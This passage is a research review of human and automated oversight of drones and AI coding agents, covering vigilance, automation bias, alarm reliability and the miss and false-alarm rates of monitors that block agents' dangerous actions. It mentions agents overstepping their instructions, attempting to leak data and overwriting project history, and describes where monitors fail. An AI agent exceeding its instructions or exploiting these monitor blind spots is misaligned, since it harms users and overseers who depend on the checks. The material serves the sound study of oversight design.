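Many users have decided not to examine every command. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point bypassed the prompts or told the software to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers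 who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices did this more often than those who knew of none.

These are self-reports from volunteers, and the survey cannot show whether knowing about incidents affected how people behaved. But developers who check code line by line can evidently sustain their attention. Many appear to have judged that the prompts, unlike the code, are not worth that attention, and taking a break would not change their judgment.

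### Breaks, feedback and planted test items

Mackworth found that a half-hour break, an interruption by telephone, or telling participants how well they were doing reduced or eliminated the decrement. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, people who had a 30-second interruption every five minutes showed much less decline in detection than those who worked without interruption.

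Rotation gives each person a break while someone else takes over. European Union aviation rules, for example, normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing. Screeners can rotate easily because each bag is a separate case. A drone crew or an agent's overseer has to tell the next person what has happened so far, and a poor handover can cause the kind of failure rotation is meant to prevent. Rotation therefore works better for reviewing separate actions than for supervising one long task.

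Reminders are easier to add but have shown less benefit. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, tried to reproduce the switching strategy of Hart's second-best performer. Nine students each completed two four-hour missions, one with periodic chimes in their headphones. The chimes did not improve performance. These students were distracted only 12% of the time, so most had little need of reminders, and some found it confusing to be told to pay attention when they already were. The most distracted student scored above average in the session with chimes, but one person's result could be chance.

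Feedback has stronger support. Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, reviewed studies in which telling people about their hits and false alarms improved performance. The benefit continued after the feedback stopped and carried over to similar tasks. But feedback requires someone to know the right answer, so overseers can't get feedback on silent defects that nobody has found.

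Planted test items solve this problem, because whoever plants an item knows the answer. Airport X-ray systems use a method called threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into images of real bags and then tells screeners whether they noticed them. The inserted pictures make targets more common and allow each screener's hit rate to be measured.

Experiments suggest that making targets temporarily more common can improve detection. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues gave participants short practice periods with frequent targets and full feedback. When participants then searched for rare targets without feedback, they kept a less strict criterion for reporting a target, though this also produces more false alarms.

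The choice of planted items matters too. In a more recent set of experiments, people searching for a rare letter T among Ls missed a smaller share of the Ts when researchers planted targets and gave feedback. When people searched for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Planting commands that delete files might therefore do little to help an overseer notice a command that sends a password to a stranger.

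Anthropic's experiment also planted a dangerous prompt, but only to measure detection. Each session had only one such prompt, so the experiment could not show whether feedback would improve a tester's later decisions. It did not compare sessions with and without breaks or rotation. To test planted prompts as a remedy, an experiment would need to show each person several at random times, give feedback to only some people, and record which safe commands people refused.

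Planting a few dangerous prompts would add work without making dangerous prompts common. If one real prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, adding 20 planted ones raises the share to 21 in 1,020, or about 2%. In the experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people still missed 16% of targets when prevalence was 10%. Removing safe prompts would also raise prevalence, and it would reduce the overseer's work. If software could identify 900 of the 999 safe actions and let them through without asking, one in 100 of the remaining prompts would be dangerous, and the overseer would have a tenth as many to read.

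## Complacency, automation bias and unfounded confidence

An overseer who receives fewer prompts still has to decide how closely to examine each one, and that decision depends partly on how reliable they think the agent is. Complacency is checking automation less than its actual reliability warrants. Automation bias is accepting automation's outputs or actions despite available evidence against them. The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty people have taking over from automation after leaving the work to it.

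Suppose a drone's navigation software estimates the aircraft's position and steers it along a route. The pilot is complacent if they rarely compare that estimate with the video, even though the software often drifts. They show automation bias if they compare the two, see a river where the map shows a road, and still believe the software. They are out of the loop if they recognize the fault at once but cannot fly the aircraft home because they have lost track of the flight and are out of practice. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divides this last problem into difficulty detecting that a system has failed and difficulty understanding what state it is in.

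Complacency and automation bias overlap in practice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that attention plays a central role in both. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, such as failing to act because the software gave no warning, and errors of commission, such as following its wrong advice. Both experts and novices are prone to complacency and automation bias. According to the review, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

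### When checking less is reasonable

Checking takes time, so examining a reliable agent's work as closely as an unreliable one's would waste effort. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > C

where p is the probability that the work contains a defect, d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss avoided by finding it now, and C is the cost of the check.

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and finds 40% of defects, and each defect found saves two hours of later repair. The check is worthwhile only if more than about 10% of the agent's tasks contain a defect (5 / (0.4 × 120)), so skipping it is sensible for an agent with defects in 5% of tasks. If a defect would take 40 hours to repair, because the agent is changing a customer database, the threshold falls to about 0.5%, and skipping the check for the same agent would be a mistake.

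An overseer can also get p wrong, because silent defects make an agent look more reliable than it is. If the agent's true defect rate is 20% but the overseer catches only 40% of the defects and never hears about the rest, the apparent rate is 8%. That is below the 10% threshold, so the overseer stops checking, even though each 5-minute check was saving almost 10 minutes on average. The overseer then finds no defects, which seems to confirm the decision.

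An agent's record of good performance may also be out of date. Richard and colleagues argue that people need a defined baseline of a system's performance to adjust how much they rely on it. An agent that accumulates memory or gains new tools may no longer match that baseline.

People check less after a run of successes. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described examining the AI's work at first, but said that once it was clearly doing a good job, "then I become mindless". Others checked less when they were in a hurry or the stakes were low. Some did this deliberately, while others realized how little they had checked only when something went wrong.

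### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency impairs detection. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The software's reliability either stayed constant or alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people using software of constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people using software of alternating reliability.

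*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with this design and 24 participants. Four gauges produced 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. The software caught 14 of them when its reliability was high and 9 when it was low, leaving 2 or 7 for the person. Whenever the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted. Participants knew the software was imperfect.

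Participants whose software varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while detection stayed low in the group whose software had constant reliability. Within the constant group, detection did not differ significantly between high and low reliability. The prevalence effect would predict better detection with the less reliable software, because it left people more than three times as many malfunctions to find. The researchers suggest that when automation's reliability doesn't change, people form a view of it early and stop revising it. However, the high- and low-reliability subgroups were small, so the experiment could have missed a real difference between them.

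For the last 20 minutes, the software caught nothing. The constant group improved but never reached the level of the variable group.

Complacency also depended on having other tasks. In the 1993 study, people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the software was. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers had told participants to focus on steering and fuel, so some of the neglect may have come from following instructions.

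A low detection rate may result from a sensible division of attention rather than complacency. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, by Bagheri and Jamieson, tests for this by calculating how often a person in a multi-task simulation should look at each task to keep the total penalty lowest. When they applied the model to earlier data, they found that people using automation with constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than they could have. But these people became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson consider inconsistent with complacency. They dispute only the explanation for the difference in detection between constant and variable reliability.

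### Taking over after a failure

Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people navigate with the help of an expert system, software that recommends or makes decisions, and then studied how they managed when it failed. Those with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Awareness suffered less when people had kept more control over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness probably fell because people shifted from active to passive processing, since people who only follow decisions do not have to work out the reasons for them.

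Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) looked for this pattern across 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They divided work into the stages of gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted automation as greater if it did more within a stage or extended to a later one. For each experiment, they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1, and averaged the results.

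| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to help in routine operation but harm recovery from failure. The workload result is weak because two experiments found strong increases and four found no effect.

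The tradeoff was sharper in six experiments where the more automated version chose the action instead of only analyzing information. The degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a takeover, though the second figure appears to come from only two of the six experiments. A coding agent that picks its own steps is in this riskier category.

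The correlations measure how consistently the experiments found effects in the same direction, but not how large those effects were. Most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using such data to predict performance in complex workplaces, which they regard as essentially unpredictable. They prefer to base design principles on observations of those workplaces.

### Bainbridge's irony of automation

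In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a general reason to expect poor recovery. The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they can, and leave people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.
2. People cannot watch attentively for long when little is happening.
3. Taking over requires skill and a current understanding of the system, which people keep up by doing the work.
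4. Automation takes that work away, and the more reliable it is, the fewer failures people get to practice on.

Automation leaves people with the hardest part of the job while making them worse at it. This would happen even to supervisors who distrust the automation, because they would also get bored and fall out of practice.

The second premise is too strong if it means that people can keep watch only for a fixed time. *Attention-Boosting Protocols*, an essay on keeping watch, cites Bainbridge's limit of about half an hour, even for highly motivated people. But the sustained decline began later among the students supervising simulated drones than in Mackworth's clock test, so the limit varies with the task. The meta-analysis supports the part of the third premise about understanding the system. Short experiments cannot show how skills fade over years, although one programmer told Dissanayake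 and colleagues that generating everything with AI was making their coding skills "rusty".

Automation can still make work safer overall, even if people catch a smaller share of failures. Suppose a better agent cuts failures from 10 to 1 per 1,000 tasks, while the share that people catch falls from 90% to 50%. Uncaught failures still drop from 1 to 0.5 per 1,000 tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude from Bainbridge's work that being able to see and undo what agents do may matter more as agents become more reliable, because people will have less practice at catching the remaining failures.

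### Silent defects in code that passed its checks

In an experiment published in October 2026, Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether programmers notice faults that trigger no alarm. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a silent defect in two. In the other two, it had an obvious fault that made the required checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem.

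Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. They had to pass required checks before moving on, but were told in the instructions that these covered only basic functions. In one task, the program was supposed to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero.

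Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable outcome. The researchers traced how far the checking got in each task.

| Step | Tasks that reached it | What happened in the others |
|---|---|---|
| Some check beyond the required one | 65 | 6 relied on the required check |
| A check aimed at a risk in the task's requirements | 40 | 23 had only generic checks; 2 defects were fixed by another route |
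| Evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 5 looked into a different risk |
| Recognizing the defect | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
| Fixing it | 26 | 4 were recognized but not fixed |

The two defects fixed outside this chain bring the total to 28.

Generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code, accounted for 23 of the 43 missed defects. A passing test is evidence of correct code only if the test would probably have failed on faulty code. About half of the solutions that passed the required checks had a silent defect. Passing an extra test that would pass with or without the defect leaves the probability of a defect at about 50%, whereas passing one with an 80% chance of exposing the defect reduces it to about 17%.

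The task required the program to ignore capital letters. One participant noticed that the supplied example did not test this and wrote a test for it, which failed. Another ran the test cases and the required check and, when both passed, assumed the solution was correct.

Complacency does not explain all of these misses. People may have chosen generic checks because they saw no need for more, or because they didn't know what else to test. Skill seems to have mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The five cases in which people produced evidence of a defect but missed what it meant are closer to automation bias, though they could also be misreadings.

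### Feeling careful, being active and checking effectively

Participants were often confident in code that was wrong. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it. It also varied little with task difficulty, ranging from 3.8 to 4.5 across six tasks, while the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%.

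Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between feeling careful, being active and checking effectively, which are easy to confuse. People feel careful when they believe they checked well. They are active when they do something observable, such as running a test or questioning the agent. They check effectively when they find and correct the defect. Participants were active in 65 of the 71 tasks but effective in 28, so anyone relying on a log that recorded only whether someone had run a test would have greatly overestimated how effective their oversight was.

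Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide than their confidence to whether they had fixed a defect, but mainly when the researchers compared the same person's ratings across tasks. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness almost a point higher, on average, on the task where they succeeded. However, they gave these ratings after the task, and finding a defect may make people feel that they were thorough.

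Time on task is also hard to interpret. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but the longer time includes repairing the code. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the tasks where they caught the defect from those where they missed it.

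After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognized the defect more often. Their confidence hardly changed. Every participant received the feedback, so the improvement could also have come from practice or from suspecting a trap. One participant did become suspicious after learning that a solution they had thought was right had failed.

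Detection could have been better than in real work because silent defects were common, which usually makes people more likely to find them, or worse because participants had little at stake. The paper does not report how often people "corrected" code that was already right, so it gives no false-alarm rate or d′.

Classifying the checks also involved judgment. One researcher classified all the messages and test code, and a second agreed on 75% of a sample. Silent reading leaves little trace, so some people may have examined the code more carefully than the record shows.

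### After a visible failure

A visible failure might interrupt complacency by reminding people that the agent can be wrong. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the task came directly after one with an obvious fault, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that the failure prompted closer checking and that a single success ended it.

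This comparison is weak. The 11 tasks came from only six people, so a few individuals could have produced the result. Tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. The gap remained statistically significant after adjusting for difficulty, but the adjustment is imprecise with so few cases. When a correct task came in between, the silent defect was always last in its round, when people may have been tired or in a hurry.

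Having seen a failure also brought no overall benefit. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the obvious fault in a round and, by the paper's count, 40% of those that came after it (the 12 and 1 successes above add up to 13 of 35, or 37%). This comparison is imperfect because by the second round everyone had already seen an obvious fault in the first. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and recommend a larger study that controls when the failure appears.

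### Approving actions without close review

In a survey of developers published by Wu and colleagues in November 2026, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Among developers who reviewed code carefully, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant, but the survey was too small to rule out a substantial one.

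The survey found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with other precautions. These developers tended to approve actions without close review more often, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so many had no systematic way to find a harmful action later.

The habits reported in these answers are not necessarily mistakes. Approving a familiar, low-risk command without studying it can be the right choice under the calculation above, and the survey did not measure whether the approved actions were harmful. Skipping review is harder to defend when errors have serious consequences. Yet developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully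 than other developers did.

Half of the respondents also said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. They knowingly accepted the gap in their understanding, unlike the participants who confidently handed in defective code.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has added or removed, were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but careful developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review sensitive actions closely.

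## Alerts and automated monitors

An overseer who approves most actions without close review needs another way to tell which ones deserve attention. Drone operators usually rely on an alarm, and people overseeing an AI agent can use an automated monitor. Both make mistakes, and people change how they use an alarm depending on the kind of mistakes it makes.

The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not checking the underlying gauges while the alarm is silent. For example, a pilot is relying on the alarm if they never look at the engine gauges because no tone has sounded. Reliance becomes complacency only if the alarm misses enough failures to make more checking worthwhile.

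An alarm's designer chooses the threshold that triggers it, which sets the balance between false alarms and misses. In Meyer's model, false alarms reduce compliance, because people learn that the alarm often sounds when nothing is wrong. Misses reduce reliance, so people go back to watching the gauges and have less attention for other work.

### Alarms in simulated drone flights

In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) studied unreliable alarms in two drone simulations with 32 and 24 participants. False alarms were associated with poorer detection of system failures, while alarms that failed to go off were associated with poorer performance on participants' other tasks.

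Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, used eye tracking to study where pilots directed their attention. In their simulation, 39 student pilots flew a drone to a series of locations, looked for small camouflaged targets on the ground, and watched a set of gauges for failures. Each pilot had ten 30-second failures. One group had no alerts, and another had perfect ones. A third group's alerts gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while a fourth group's missed three failures and gave one false alarm.

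| Measure | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Alerts prone to false alarms | Alerts prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Share of viewing time on the gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Ground targets found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Every group detected every failure when workload was low, and the alerts only made pilots faster. When workload was high, pilots whose alerts were prone to false alarms detected fewer than half as many failures as pilots with no alerts, although their alerts sounded for nine of the ten failures. These pilots took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with 4 or 5 seconds in the other groups with alerts. They then took about 7 seconds longer than pilots with perfect alerts to check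 the gauges and respond.

Pilots whose alerts tended to miss failures looked promptly when an alert sounded. But they spent more time watching the gauges than pilots with no alerts and found fewer targets on the ground, though the difference in targets was only marginally significant. With about ten pilots in each group and ten failures per pilot, all these percentages are rough.

False alarms may also reduce reliance, which Meyer's model does not predict. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while monitoring a hard-to-read gauge. A failure occurred in half of the 80 trials. One alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials, and another gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Sensitivity to failures (d′) was 3.03 without an alarm, 2.61 with the alarm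 that missed failures and 2.04 with the one that gave false alarms. Students who got false alarms also followed the target less accurately than students with a perfect alarm, even while the alarm was silent, apparently because they no longer trusted its silence as well as its alarms.

Whether false alarms or misses do more damage seems to depend on the task. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) tested alerts about nearby air traffic and found that missed conflicts harmed performance, while a ratio of four false alarms to each miss improved it. A dissertation by Colcombe found instead that aids with more false alarms harmed the work people did alongside monitoring. Grading the alerts by likelihood did not remove this harm.

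### Sound and touch

Most drone displays are visual, but a sound can reach a pilot who is looking elsewhere. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, had 24 pilots fly one or two simulated drones at a time. Pilots did worse on all three of their tasks when flying two drones. Presenting some information by sound, including system failures, improved their performance and reduced the decline caused by adding the second drone.

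Sounds can also interfere with each other. Donmez, Cummings and Graham (2009), in *Auditory Decision Aiding in Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, had 39 US military personnel supervise one simulated drone and then four, or the reverse. Some heard a single beep when a drone left its course. Others heard a continuous sound, like wind in an open car, that grew more intense as a drone drifted. Those with the continuous sound corrected the course 1.9 seconds (19%) sooner. But with four drones, they responded more slowly when a drone was going to be late at a target, possibly because the continuous sound drowned out the beep that signaled lateness.

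The continuous sound made people faster, but the experiment provides little evidence on whether it helped them notice more course deviations, because they missed only 9 of 312. The beep was also a weak comparison, because it lasted about 8 milliseconds and two-thirds of the people who heard beeps said the beeps were hard to tell from background noise.

Vibration can replace sound when a control room is noisy. In another simulated control station, people responded about as well to wrist vibrations as to sounds when either accompanied a visual alert. Combining the two may help more. In *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi sensory cues* (2013), 60 people searched for targets on several screens, and those given both sound and touch cues did substantially better than those given neither.

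A sound or vibration could shorten the time an agent waits before its overseer notices. This wait was the largest delay in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment. Such alerts cannot help with defects that produce no signal.

### How reliable an aid has to be

An alarm can be wrong so often that people do better without it. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon looked for the point at which this happens, using 35 comparisons from 16 studies of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They defined reliability as the share of all events that the aid classifies correctly:

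reliability = (hits + correct passes) / all events

They scored each comparison by whether the aid significantly improved performance, significantly harmed it or did neither, and fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval: 63% to 77%). Below that point, an aid was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

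Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, redid the analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance, and obtained this line:

effect = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The effect, which is the aid's benefit in standard deviations, reaches zero at 4.64 / 7.11, or about 65%. This threshold is close to the earlier estimate but much less certain, with a confidence interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a threshold.

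Measured reliability also depends on which uneventful moments count as events. The researchers applied their 70% threshold to software that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft. The software met the threshold when they counted every case in which it correctly gave no warning, but not when they left all those cases out. The same problem makes 70% useless as a standard for monitoring agents, because a monitor that never objects would meet it whenever danger is rare.

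### False alarms when danger is rare

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an early version of the monitor that now replaces most approval prompts. The monitor's first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. The second stage reasons about the actions the first flagged and allows most of them. Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade the monitor to allow a harmful action.

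| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Based on the false-alarm rate and the misses on the 52 real actions, the second stage raises the monitor's d′ from about 2.9 to 3.6 and its c from about −0.1 to 0.8. The monitor then has a higher threshold for objecting, but it is also better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones.

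Most alerts can be false even when the false-alarm rate is this low. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the monitor would catch 83% of them, or about 8, and block 0.4% of the 9,990 safe actions, or about 40. Only 8 of its 48 alerts, or one in six, would be real. This share depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are, which Anthropic does not report.

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
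|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

With 10 dangerous actions, the first stage alone would catch about one more than the full system but give 849 false alarms, so only one alert in 92 would be real. The full system's miss rate is uncertain because it is based on 52 actions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, but the share of real alerts stays between 15% and 19% across that range.

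If a product sent every alert to the overseer, five out of six would be false in this example, and the drone experiments suggest that the overseer would respond more slowly or stop responding. Claude Code avoids most of this problem by returning a blocked action to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the task. The user has to step in only after repeated blocks. A false alarm then usually means that the agent has to try again, and the user does not learn to ignore alarms.

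The number of blocks is not good evidence that a monitor is useful. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one company included a block, and presents this as a sign that the monitor is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a set of proposed changes does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. The user could in principle catch these cases, because they know what they meant.

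### Adding a person to the monitor

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers shows how much a person would have added to the monitor. Both judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Monitor allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the monitor or the testers can stop a command, together they stop 943, which raises detection from 89.0% with the monitor alone to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116), a gap that chance would rarely produce. If their misses had been unrelated to the monitor's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognize.

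If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, catching one more of every 176 dangerous commands would require a person to read about 176,000 prompts. A monitor that removes most dangerous actions also makes the remaining ones rarer, about one in 5,900 in the earlier example, so the prevalence effect would probably lower a person's hit rate further.

Letting a person overrule the monitor has a different risk, which is that fewer commands would be stopped. If both had to object, they would have stopped only 137 commands, or 13%. That figure is too pessimistic as a forecast, because the testers saw an ordinary prompt and no warning. However, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Coding With "Enemy"*, found that warnings from a monitor helped developers but many overrode them.

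People often give too little weight to a good detector. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged whether a signal was present, using an aid with a sensitivity (d′) of 3 that also displayed a certainty rating. They did little better than the least efficient strategy the researchers modeled for combining a participant's judgment with the aid's. They also used the aid less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's judgments.

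The testers' results may not hold for experts working on their own projects, who have more to lose. An expert who caught half of the dangerous commands the monitor missed would raise joint detection to 995 commands, or 94.5%. That is one more catch for every 18 dangerous commands, which could easily justify the expert's effort when the commands change a customer database.

Some evidence suggests that experts can do this. Anthropic tested its monitor on 52 real actions, some of them taken from sessions where an employee had refused the action, and the monitor missed 17% of the set. Selecting actions that people had refused favors people, so the set cannot be used to estimate their hit rate. But Anthropic says that switching to the monitor is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action.

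People can also make up for an alarm's misses when they expect them. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students noticed 95% of the failures that the miss-prone alarm missed. They knew it was prone to misses, and a failure occurred in every second trial. An overseer whose monitor rarely misses anything dangerous has much less reason to keep looking.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. This favors the monitor, but users chose their own settings, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

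### Escalating everything

A cautious designer might have the monitor pass every doubtful action to a person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that this can make a system less safe, because each prompt about a harmless action uses up attention that the reviewer needs for a dangerous one. The argument rests on a simulation. Turan scored 125 agent actions for risk, most of them deliberately difficult, and represented the human reviewer with a formula:

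r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, n is the number of actions reviewed so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20% at the 65th.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
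|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse at each capacity in the simulation. But this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, as Turan acknowledges, and the rate at which they tire is also assumed. The simulated reviewer never recovers with rest. It also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. People like them would still miss most dangerous commands if they were shown fewer prompts.

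Escalating less also requires a monitor that can distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones, and Turan's could not on these difficult cases. It could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too. Turan also had a language model judge the actions in the role of reviewers with different attitudes to risk. One simulated reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while another called only 45 safe. A monitor's false-alarm rate therefore depends partly on whose judgment counts as correct.

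### AI models as supervisors

A monitor could also correct an agent's mistakes instead of only blocking them. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested five AI models as supervisors of agents that handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor saw the run so far and could replace that action with another, but only once per run. It did not know whether the run would fail.

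The researchers then restored the simulation to the moment of the intervention. They let the agent finish the task five times after the supervisor's action and five times after its own original action. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the intervention, and it gives the supervisor no credit for fixing mistakes that the agent would have corrected anyway.

| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention (of 62) | Successful runs with an intervention (of 25) | Gain in success rate on failing runs |
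|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 2 | 45.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 3 | 43.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 1 | 35.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 8 | 32.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 3 | 30.6 points |

All five supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run, so their hit rates were almost the same, but results depended heavily on what they did when they intervened. GPT-6.1 Sol was the weakest supervisor, yet it was among the best at diagnosing the same failures afterwards. When it saw the whole run and knew the run had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points.

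When monitoring live runs, GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early. In 81% of its interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as an order or a policy, but the agent could then still make the same mistake. The three other models that Canale and Soulis tested on both live monitoring and explaining past failures showed no significant difference between the two tasks. Still, a developer who chooses a monitor by how well it explains past failures could end up with one that is poor at preventing new ones.

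In this test, 71% of runs failed, far more than most users would tolerate. If only 10 of 100 runs were heading for failure and GPT-6 Luna intervened at the same rates, it would intervene in all 10 and in about 29 of the other 90, so only about a quarter of its interventions would be warranted. False alarms did little harm in the simulation because the agents usually completed the task anyway.

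## Displays that improved detection in drone and monitoring experiments

An automated monitor helps only with dangers it can detect. To notice other dangers, people depend on what the display shows and how easily they can find the relevant part. Designers of drone and naval displays have tested several ways of making anomalies easier to see. However, many of their experiments measured speed, workload or preference, and a display can improve all of these without helping people notice more anomalies.

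### Mosaics of recent video

A drone's camera shows each patch of ground only while the aircraft passes over it. A mosaic, one of the remedies for the keyhole effect, keeps that ground on the screen longer. Software finds matching features in successive frames, shifts each frame so the features line up, and draws it over the earlier ones. A "temporally local" mosaic uses only recent frames.

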